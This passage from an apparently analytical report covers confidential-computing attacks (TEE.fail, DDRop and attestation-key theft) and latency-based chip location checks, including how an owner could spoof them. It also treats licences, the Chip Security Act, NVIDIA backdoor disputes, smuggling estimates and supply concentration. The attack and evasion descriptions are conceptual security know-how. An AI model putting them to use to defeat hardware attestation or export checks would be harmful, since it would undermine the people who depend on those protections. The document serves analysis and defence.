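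*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by the WireTap researchers, extended their method to DDR5 memory using second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues) had already shown that an observer of memory traffic could learn which addresses a protected program was using, but earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The *TEE.fail* attack extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but this did not protect against an attacker observing the memory bus. The attack takes about three minutes, according to a news report that Schneier quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

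DDRop drops some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first attack to use an interposer to interfere actively with DDR5 memory rather than only observe it. The team came from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google. In TDX's default mode, they could switch a victim's virtual machine into a debugging state, copy its memory and then restore the original data to hide the attack. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so if attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 97% chance of succeeding within five. The team informed Intel and AMD before publishing, and also released the board's design (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). The $159 cost does not include the team's research,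 but others will not have to repeat that research because the design is public.

### The price of encrypting a terabyte

The two companies' server TEEs encrypt memory in a way that depends on only three things:

stored value = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at one address, and "yes" always appears on the wires as 7F and "no" as 2C. An observer who learns which is which can read every later answer without the key. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited this kind of repetition.

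The formula also does not guarantee freshness, meaning that a value is the latest one written. Suppose an administrator withdraws a user's access, and the program overwrites "allowed" with "refused". If that write never reaches the memory, the old value stays there and decrypts correctly to "allowed". The processor cannot detect that the value is out of date, and DDRop exploits this.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for ordinary PCs, added a value that changed at every write:

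stored value = E(key, address, counter, data)

It also checked the data's integrity, so it could detect an old or altered value. But this version supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these protections on servers to support a terabyte.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the processor handles memory in blocks of 64 bytes and keeps an 8-byte counter for each. A terabyte has about 17 billion blocks, and their counters would fill 128 gigabytes, an eighth of the memory. An attacker could replace these counters with old ones, so the counters need their own counters, and so on until the remaining counters fit inside the processor. With eight counters to a block, this takes 8 levels of counters for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. A program that reads one value might have to wait while the processor checks several counters.

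Performance was therefore a real reason for the change. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Intel also discontinued the PC version partly because it was slow. Intel has indicated that it cannot repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so a complete fix will require new chips.

### What one stolen key can do

Intel gives every processor that supports these TEEs its own certification key and signs a certificate for it. The processor uses this key to certify the attestation keys that sign its reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted a certification key, created their own attestation keys and signed reports for software running with no protection. A verifier would accept those reports because the chain of signatures leads back to Intel.

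The stolen key does not decrypt the memory of other servers. It lets a thief pass off any computer as a protected one, and a customer who believes the report may send the thief a model's decryption key. A verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor therefore depends on the worst-guarded one. Suppose there are a million such processors, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its key in a given year. Then

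chance that at least one key leaks = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If the verifier accepts only 1,000 processors that it knows, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

An attacker may also be able to redirect customers from a well-guarded server to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual internet encryption. The team tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none prevented the attack. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

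### From the processor to the GPU

None of the five attacks extracted the key that an NVIDIA GPU uses to sign its attestation report. The GPU's memory is also harder to reach because it is inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues point out that opening the package to probe it would risk destroying the chip.

However, the customer obtains the GPU's report through the confidential virtual machine on the main processor. If the processor's report is false, the customer has no reason to believe that the GPU is connected to a protected machine, or even that it is in the same computer as the processor. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chatbot's interface outside any TEE, and it still passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's checks.

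Both reports had valid signatures, but nothing trustworthy connected them. A customer who checked only the GPU's certificates would not have noticed. Ascend-CC, which does not rely on the processor, should avoid this weakness.

Some designers of confidential AI systems still assume more protection than the processors provide. Schambach and colleagues include memory probing among the attacks that EnclaveX should withstand, but they tested EnclaveX on a server with Intel Xeon 6 processors, a family that Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists as affected.

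### Why Intel and AMD call these attacks out of scope

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the set of attacks it is meant to resist. Intel gave the same reason for not listing WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel (2025) added that it had described these limits in 2021, and that customers should understand how well the machines they trust are guarded. NVIDIA learned of TEE.fail in June 2025 and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

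The companies disclosed these limits, but excluding physical attacks is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for buying confidential computing, which the BadRAM team summarised as "TEEs lock out the cloud provider". *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, notes that one company usually owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor. The customer therefore has to trust that company not to attack the hardware, while distrusting its software.

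AMD has sometimes released fixes for attacks it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for an attack that requires physical access, and describes them as an additional layer of defence. AMD seems willing to fix such flaws when new firmware is enough. But AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* promised no mitigations for a memory attack that some of the BadRAM researchers reported.

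### A cloud customer who distrusts the operator

Customers who want protection from the cloud company itself have the best reason to object to the exclusion of physical attacks. The company's technicians open servers as part of their job, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list contractors, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access as other risks. Confidential computing still protects these customers from intruders who take over the hypervisor remotely, and from administrators who cannot enter the server room. A large cloud company would also risk its reputation by attacking its own customers, which is a good commercial reason to trust it, but these customers hoped not to have to rely on that trust.

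The exclusion is much harder to defend where strangers provide the servers. Some blockchain projects let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, uses TDX so that participants need not trust each other. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract secret settings and trade ahead of other users without detection. An AI service that rented GPUs from anonymous owners would have the same problem.

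### A laboratory that guards its own building

An AI company that owns its machines and guards its building can more reasonably accept the vendors' position. An attacker first has to get past the guards, and rules such as the SL5 Standard's two-person requirement make it harder for an insider to act alone. An interposer also sits visibly between a module and its slot, so inspectors are far more likely to find one than to find a hardware Trojan. A module modified before delivery would be harder to spot.

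Guards cannot stop remote attacks on the same TEEs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC processors derive their attestation keys. Updating a processor after this secret has been extracted would probably not restore trust in it. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack on AMD's technology, in which a malicious hypervisor interferes with the routing of data inside the processor and can then read protected memory or forge attestation reports. A laboratory therefore has to install firmware fixes quickly and keep intruders out of the hypervisor, in addition to physically securing the hardware.

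Locked doors also do not help if the laboratory's verifier accepts a report from someone else's processor. The laboratory knows which processors it owns, so it can easily restrict the verifier to reports from those.

### A government checking another party's chips

A government may want to confirm that a foreign company or another state uses its AI chips only for permitted work. The inspected party owns the machines and can study them for years, breaking some to learn how to attack the rest. Vendors' threat models exclude almost everything such an owner might try, so attestation from today's processors is weak evidence that the chips are used only as permitted.

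Registering each processor in advance would not help much, because the owner could extract every processor's key. If this took half an hour per machine, 10,000 machines would take 5,000 hours, or about a month for 30 technicians. The equipment would cost very little compared with the servers. The owner could then run whatever it liked and send the government correct-looking reports from the registered processors.

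A GPU's own signature is better evidence, because its key is inside the chip. But a state laboratory might be able to extract such a key, even though academics with cheap equipment have not. A government would do better to combine attestation with inspections and seals on the machines, so that the owner has to defeat several independent checks.

### Guards, enclosures and better memory protection

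Guarded facilities are the most practical protection for now, since many data centres already have locks, cameras and staff checks. But customers usually have to take the operator's word for how well these measures work. The measures also offer little protection from the operator itself or from a government with a warrant.

A tamper-responding enclosure protects a machine even when nobody is watching. Sensors detect an attempt to open it, and the device erases its keys. Small security devices have used this method for decades, but AI servers are large and hot and need repairs. If 3% of a company's 10,000 servers needed a new part each year, technicians would trigger the sensors 300 times a year during routine repairs. Each time, someone would have to inspect the machine and issue new keys. The enclosure would also have to let cooling through without letting a probe in.

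Chip makers can build some of this protection into the silicon. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Amir reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (2026) that the protection also covers the back of the silicon. These chips are for devices outside data centres, and protecting the chip does not by itself secure a separate memory module. But the announcement suggests that some customers will pay for resistance to physical attack.

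Stronger memory protection would deal with the cause. Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors already offer an optional "cryptographic integrity" mode, which Intel says helps against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode also stops DDRop from changing another customer's virtual machine. However, it does not provide freshness (a guarantee that memory returns the latest data written), and an attacker can still use DDRop to forge the attestation of a machine the attacker started. Customers should still ask for this mode where it is available.

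Designers could also put more memory inside the processor's package, as GPU makers do, so that no exposed slot remains. This would probably make interposers useless against that memory. But packaged memory is expensive, and the owner cannot replace or expand it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, while server TEEs aim to support a terabyte.

### Revoking keys and naming the owner

If Intel or AMD learns that someone has stolen a processor's key, it can revoke the key, and verifiers will stop accepting it. But a competent thief will hide the theft, and a false report made with a stolen key looks like a genuine one. A vendor could instead revoke a whole generation of vulnerable processors, but that would shut out every honest customer who owned one. Responding to TEE.fail this way would affect most of the server processors people want to use for AI.

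Verifiers can limit the damage by accepting only processors that a trusted organisation has registered. In TEE Anchor, the organisation signs a certificate for each processor that contains the processor's unique number. The verifier checks the ordinary attestation report first, then confirms that the report and the certificate contain the same number. A report signed with a key stolen from an unregistered processor fails this test. Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds of extra delay on Intel's TEEs, whereas similar designs that use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) need 300 to 550 milliseconds to obtain the TPM's report. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

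Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, but only for its own processors. AMD can issue keys that identify the cloud company running a machine, mainly for companies registered with AMD. The Proof of Cloud Alliance also records where each processor is. This gives stronger evidence but takes more work, because registration can involve witnesses who visit the machine and tags that reveal tampering, and members must approve each addition by majority vote. Apple's ledger of the Google servers in Private Cloud Compute should offer similar protection against unknown machines.

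Registration is cheap enough that any organisation with its own servers should consider it, but the customer must then trust the organisation's guards. It also fails if someone copied a processor's key before the organisation bought the machine, since the number stays the same. Sakurai suggests resetting the relevant secrets on delivery, where the processor allows it. TEE Anchor's certificate identifies a server's owner but not its location, so if a thief carries a registered server out of the building, the certificate remains valid until the organisation notices and revokes it.

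## Location checks and the dispute over backdoors, 2024–2026

An AI accelerator smuggled from a data centre in Malaysia to one in China still starts with genuine firmware, holds its identity key and passes attestation. Since 2024, researchers and American lawmakers have proposed using these features to check where exported chips are and what they are doing. Some of these proposals would also disable chips held by unauthorised users.

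### From protecting the owner to checking on the owner

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued for such checks in its January 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*. It said that export controls had to be very broad to work, which hurt American companies, and that smugglers were already getting around them. If chips could enforce some of the rules themselves, CNAS argued, the government could restrict fewer customers.

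CNAS pointed out that much of the technology was already in use. iPhones block unauthorised apps, and Google remotely verifies the chips in its data centres. Some multiplayer games use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to stop cheating. The games are the closest precedent because the TPM in a player's own computer provides evidence about that player to someone else.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Their mechanisms include location verification, licences that a chip needs to run, and signed reports of what a chip has computed. All of these depend on verified firmware, since altered firmware could send false reports. They also depend on keys that the chip's owner cannot read, since the owner could otherwise load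 them into another machine.

The owner therefore becomes a possible attacker. This revives the old dispute over who controls a PC, but with a government seeking the control.

### Finding a chip by its response time

Attestation does not show where a machine is, but the time a chip takes to reply can give a limit:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
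3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. Other landmarks do the same, and the regulator combines the results.

No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go to the chip and back, it has travelled at most 3,000 km, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the landmark. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km, but this lower limit holds only if the whole route is fibre. An owner might use a radio or satellite link for part of it, so a regulator who expects cheating should use 1,500 km.

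Whether that is precise enough depends on the landmark's distance from China. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Bangkok is only about 830 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive within 5.5 milliseconds to rule out China.

An owner who delays the reply by another 10 milliseconds doubles the limit to 3,000 km. The delay cannot make the chip look closer than it is, but it can make the chip's location uncertain. A 20-millisecond reply to Singapore could come from a chip nearby or from one in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst in such cases. This would be hard on honest owners with slow connections.

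Unusually fast replies are a bigger concern because they can make a chip seem closer than it is. Internet cables rarely run straight, so some methods convert time to distance using typical speeds instead of the speed of light. Suppose a regulator assumes 50 km for each millisecond of the round trip and estimates that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds is 500 km away. If the chip uses a direct private fibre, it could be 1,000 km away. The speed-of-light limit would still be correct, so regulators should use typical speeds only as a guide.

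Putting a relay near the landmark to pass messages to a chip abroad would not help the owner, because the signature still has to come from the chip. If the chip is 2,500 km away, the reply takes at least 16.7 milliseconds, however many relays there are.

If the owner extracts the chip's key, a computer beside the landmark can sign the reply in under a millisecond while the chip works in another country. The measurement then accurately locates the copied key instead of the chip. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with cheap equipment, though none has publicly done so with an NVIDIA GPU.

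In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, which is encouraging, but telling a million GPUs apart would be much harder.

In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) reports a demonstration of response-time checks on NVIDIA H100s. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware). Neither case shows how well the checks would work against an owner trying to defeat them.

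The checks also conflict with the strictest way of protecting model weights, which is to keep the chips on a network with no outside connections. A chip on such a network cannot respond to a landmark server on the internet. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open problem, and for now such a site would need human inspectors.

### Licences that run out

An offline licence can stop a chip, whereas a location check only provides information. The chip's maker or a regulator issues a signed licence for a set amount of work. A meter in the chip counts the work, and the chip shuts down or slows when the licence is used up.

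The meter could count clock cycles, the steps by which a processor keeps time. If a chip runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a licence for 30 days of continuous use would allow

1.5 billion × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 3.9 × 10^15 cycles

If smugglers took the chip after ten days of such use, they would get at most another 20 days of full-speed work from it, and nobody would have to find the chip or send it a command to enforce that limit.

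The licence is signed to prevent forgery, and it includes the number of the chip it is for so that the owner cannot use it on others. It also has a serial number that rises with each new licence. O'Gara and colleagues propose that the chip reject any licence with a lower serial number than the last one it used. Taken literally, this would let an owner load the latest licence repeatedly, so the chip must also reject a licence with an equal number.

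A licence adds a second condition to secure boot's signature check. Intel has already used licences commercially, selling ones that unlock extra features of its server processors.

CNAS proposed a protected security module on each data-centre AI chip that would block the chip unless its firmware, software and any required licence were up to date. It estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make this secure enough. In the meantime, they could add a basic licence to exported chips through a firmware update. CNAS acknowledged that commercial designs generally do not protect against a well-equipped attacker who has the chip, and the cheap attacks published since then support this. Chips that show when they have been tampered with, combined with occasional inspections, would be a good intermediate step.

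### Proving what a chip has computed

A government may care more about whether a chip is training a very powerful model than about where the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could count their operations and sign the totals. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Signed totals would be good evidence about the chips that produced them, but the owner could leave some chips out. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 30,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. If the company submits totals from only 20,000 chips, the sum is 6.9 × 10^25, and the training run appears well under the threshold.

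The regulator therefore also needs to know which chips were working together. O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips identify one another before exchanging data, or that makers sell them in fixed groups with only slow connections outside the group. Both measures would make hidden chips harder to use, but they would complicate repairs and become less effective as developers learn to train models across distant sites. This trend would weaken location checks and licences less, because they apply to each chip separately.

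### How much smuggling there is

There is strong evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the total is very uncertain. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

More recently, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that computing power equal to that of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of all China's AI computing power. The estimate's 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

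Epoch AI started from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this. In the larger one, US prosecutors accused several Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through another company. They alleged in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, though they appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs. NVIDIA could account for about 86,000 of them, and the missing 50,000 may or may not be in China.

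The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. If the 300,000 were a quarter of the total, it would be 1.2 million, and if they were 80%, it would be 375,000. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of 25%, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and then reduced the result because some allegations may be false. It also made a separate estimate from the number of dealers selling banned chips in China. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are close enough to support the estimate. The agreement with CNAS is weaker support because Epoch AI based its dealer estimate partly on CNAS's work.

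NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks. By December 2026, Huang had told a Senate hearing that some of NVIDIA's chips had ended up in China despite the restrictions.

Location checks could have helped in a case like Megaspeed's, where the chips disappeared after delivery. They would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips would be where they are supposed to be. Epoch AI left such rentals out of its estimate.

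Other measures could catch smugglers earlier. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital shipping documents that are harder to fake. These measures need no change to the chip and would be worth having anyway, but they would not reveal whether a buyer resold the chips a year later.

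### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, first planned a bill that would have required rules for tracking AI chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting, Reuters reported in 2025. The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven other House members introduced on 15 May 2025, focused on tracking. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would have required makers to include location technology in their chips before exporting them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month.

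The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several "chip security mechanisms", and one is enough. The main options are:

- periodic audits at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- attestations from companies, which here means written declarations and not the signed reports that a chip produces
- signals with which a GPU reports its location when it comes online

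These options differ greatly in strength. A declaration relies on the company's honesty, and a smuggler's front company would sign a false one. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for the same reason.

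The committee also gave the Commerce Department more time. The last column of the table assumes that the March version became law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | December 2027 |
| Require reports of failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | December 2027 |
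| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require the stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | "Shall" | "May", within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Untested" is fair if it means at full scale and against determined owners, since O'Gara and colleagues list accuracy, false alarms and operation across millions of chips as open questions. "Infeasible" is harder to defend, because audits are an old technique and the March version requires only methods that are feasible when the law takes effect.

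NVIDIA may privately agree that it could implement chip tracking. Foster told MIT Technology Review that its representatives had responded to technical questions about the bill with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) dates the original article to 12 November 2026. This is one side's account of a private conversation, since Foster cosponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine.

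NVIDIA's own software makes Foster's account more believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Fleet Intelligence suggests that chips are not very difficult to locate when the customer cooperates, but a smuggler would have no reason to use it.

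In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill to the annual defence act, along with two others on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the final approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

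Negotiators released the defence bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post and other outlets, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Neither report describes the act's deadlines or options, which may have changed since March. The defence bill was not yet law on 9 December, but Congress was expected to vote within days and has passed one every year for more than half a century.

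Passing the act would not by itself catch smugglers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, has very limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If thousands of chips stopped responding to location checks because of network faults and a few hundred because of smuggling, the bureau's staff would have to work out which chips had been smuggled.

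### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator told NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit documents. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) describes the concern as tracking and remote shutdown technology built into the chip.

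The CAC gave two grounds in the statement quoted by TRT World (2025): American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. The first was true, but a bill to require tracking is not evidence that chips already on sale have it. The CAC neither named the experts nor published any technical findings.

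The claim about mature technology resembles one by Foster, who told Reuters that much of what chip tracking needed was already built into NVIDIA's chips. Independent experts agreed. They meant parts such as protected keys and verified firmware, which could support tracking if someone wrote the software for it. The CAC treated this capability as an existing backdoor.

The CAC may also have had commercial or political motives. The United States had allowed H20 sales again that July, and China later restricted imports of the chip. But Chinese buyers had good reason to worry even if the H20 had no backdoor, because American politicians were openly discussing how to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from working. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, thought it normal to summon a company over security concerns, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). Chinese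 experts warned that a proven backdoor would badly damage NVIDIA's business worldwide.

### NVIDIA's case against built-in controls

NVIDIA answered both Beijing and Washington in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, stating that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company notes that they run medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a sudden shutdown could kill people.

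David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued that a built-in shut-off would be a permanent flaw and, as 3DTested reports, a gift to hackers. He compared it to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA's cautionary example, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, was the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s designed to let the government recover users' keys. NVIDIA prefers software features that the user controls, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

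A strong argument against a remote shut-off is that anyone who stole the key used to send the command could disable a large part of the world's AI computing power at once. Engineers also cannot easily repair a flaw in the circuits of chips already sold.

An offline licence avoids the remote command but has related weaknesses. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip keeps the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can change. If a thief stole the matching private key, the issuer could not replace the public key in existing chips, and the thief could sell licences for all of them. An attacker could also block the licence servers until honest owners' chips began to stop working. Longer licences would give the issuer more time to recover, but would also let smugglers use each chip for longer.

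The argument is much weaker against a location check. A chip can answer a landmark just by signing a random number, which NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already do for attestation. The new risk is mostly to privacy, because the landmarks' operator would learn where a company keeps its chips and roughly how many it has there.

| Mechanism | What happens to a chip in the wrong place | What a hostile operator of the system could do |
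|---|---|---|
| Location check | It keeps working, and an official may receive a report | Learn where customers' chips are |
| Offline licence | It stops or slows when the licence runs out | Refuse to renew customers' licences |
| Remote shut-off | It stops on command | Stop many customers' chips at once |

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it forbids the feature NVIDIA fears most. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill may not be construed as requiring kill switches or backdoors. This provision answers the claim that the bill mandates a shut-off, but it may not reassure foreign buyers for long, because a later Congress can change it. Foster has said that a stricter bill will follow in 2027, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss using location data to deactivate chips in prohibited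 countries.

A licence requirement would matter greatly to a buyer assessing supply continuity. A company that owns 10,000 accelerators can normally keep using them after an export ban, losing only those that fail. If the accelerators needed a new licence every 30 days, a foreign government could stop almost all of them within about a month. CNAS suggested giving chip makers that add such features easier access to export markets, but customers may prefer a less capable chip that nobody can switch off.

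No one has publicly demonstrated a backdoor or kill switch in the H20 or any other NVIDIA data-centre GPU. But outsiders cannot confirm NVIDIA's denial, because much of its firmware is secret and tests could miss a dormant circuit like A2. The evidence for smuggling is much stronger and includes indictments and a guilty plea over chips believed to have reached China.

NVIDIA signs the firmware its GPUs accept, so even without a hidden feature it could issue an update that disabled them in certain countries. The US government could try to order such an update. Owners who distrust an update can currently keep the old version, but CNAS's security module would block the chip until they installed the current firmware.

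## Continuity of chips, software and computing power, 2024–2026

A government can deprive a customer of computing power by refusing an export licence, without controlling the chip's firmware. A fire, a software fault or a richer buyer can also leave the customer without machines. In February 2024, TC260-003 asked Chinese AI providers to assess their supply of chips, software, tools and computing power. Over the next three years, serious interruptions affected all four.

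### Who makes the parts of an AI chip

An AI accelerator needs a die (the piece of silicon that does the calculations), high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacks of fast memory chips) and a packaging step that joins them. The factory that makes the die needs lithography machines, which print circuits with light.

| What is needed | Main suppliers | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge dies | TSMC of Taiwan | Samsung, Intel and, some way behind, China's SMIC |
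| Packaging | TSMC, with a process called CoWoS | Intel and specialist assembly companies |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Chinese makers, some generations behind |
| The most advanced lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands | None on the market |

TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI. Its share of the whole contract-manufacturing market, which includes older kinds of chip, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026)). Samsung came next with 5.9%. The shares of the ten largest companies give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration of about 5,350. For advanced chips alone, TSMC's share contributes about 8,100. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC grew about four times as fast as its rivals in 2025, widening its lead.

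These shares do not show which step limits output. Epoch AI estimated that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced dies. These companies could have outbid phone makers for more dies, but there was hardly any packaging or HBM left to buy. The figures are approximate because Epoch AI inferred chip sales from companies' revenue, but errors in them are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

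TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity quickly. It rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI's benchmarks. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC strengthening foundry leadership amid strong AI and packaging demand* projected 100,000 by the end of 2026. TrendForce reports that the company now runs ten packaging plants. But by mid-2026 TSMC's most advanced die factories were also running at full capacity.

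Epoch AI also reports that a factory typically makes the die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. Accelerators would therefore keep arriving for about four months if TSMC's die factories stopped, or about two months if only its packaging plants stopped. A replacement factory would take years to build.

ASML's position is even stronger because it is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced this light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028.

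### The memory shortage

No government ordered the largest interruption of 2026. Counterpoint found that worldwide revenue from DRAM memory rose 369% in a year to almost $200 billion in the third quarter, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Shipments rose only about 4%, so

average price per bit = 4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5 times the previous year's

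The contract price of one common memory chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

AI caused most of this, both through demand for HBM and because AI agents do much of their work on ordinary server processors, which use standard memory. Data centres therefore compete with phone and PC makers for output from the same factories. Phone and PC shipments fell about 20%, and Samsung's phone division lost money while its memory business made record profits.

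Cloud companies can outbid phone makers, but they pay heavily for it. In TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), the large cloud companies' capital spending rises 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, while memory's share of it goes from 47% to 68%. If their spending in 2025 was 100, the forecast works out as follows:

| Year | Total | Memory | Everything else |
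|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 198 | 93 | 105 |
| 2027 | 297 | 202 | 95 |

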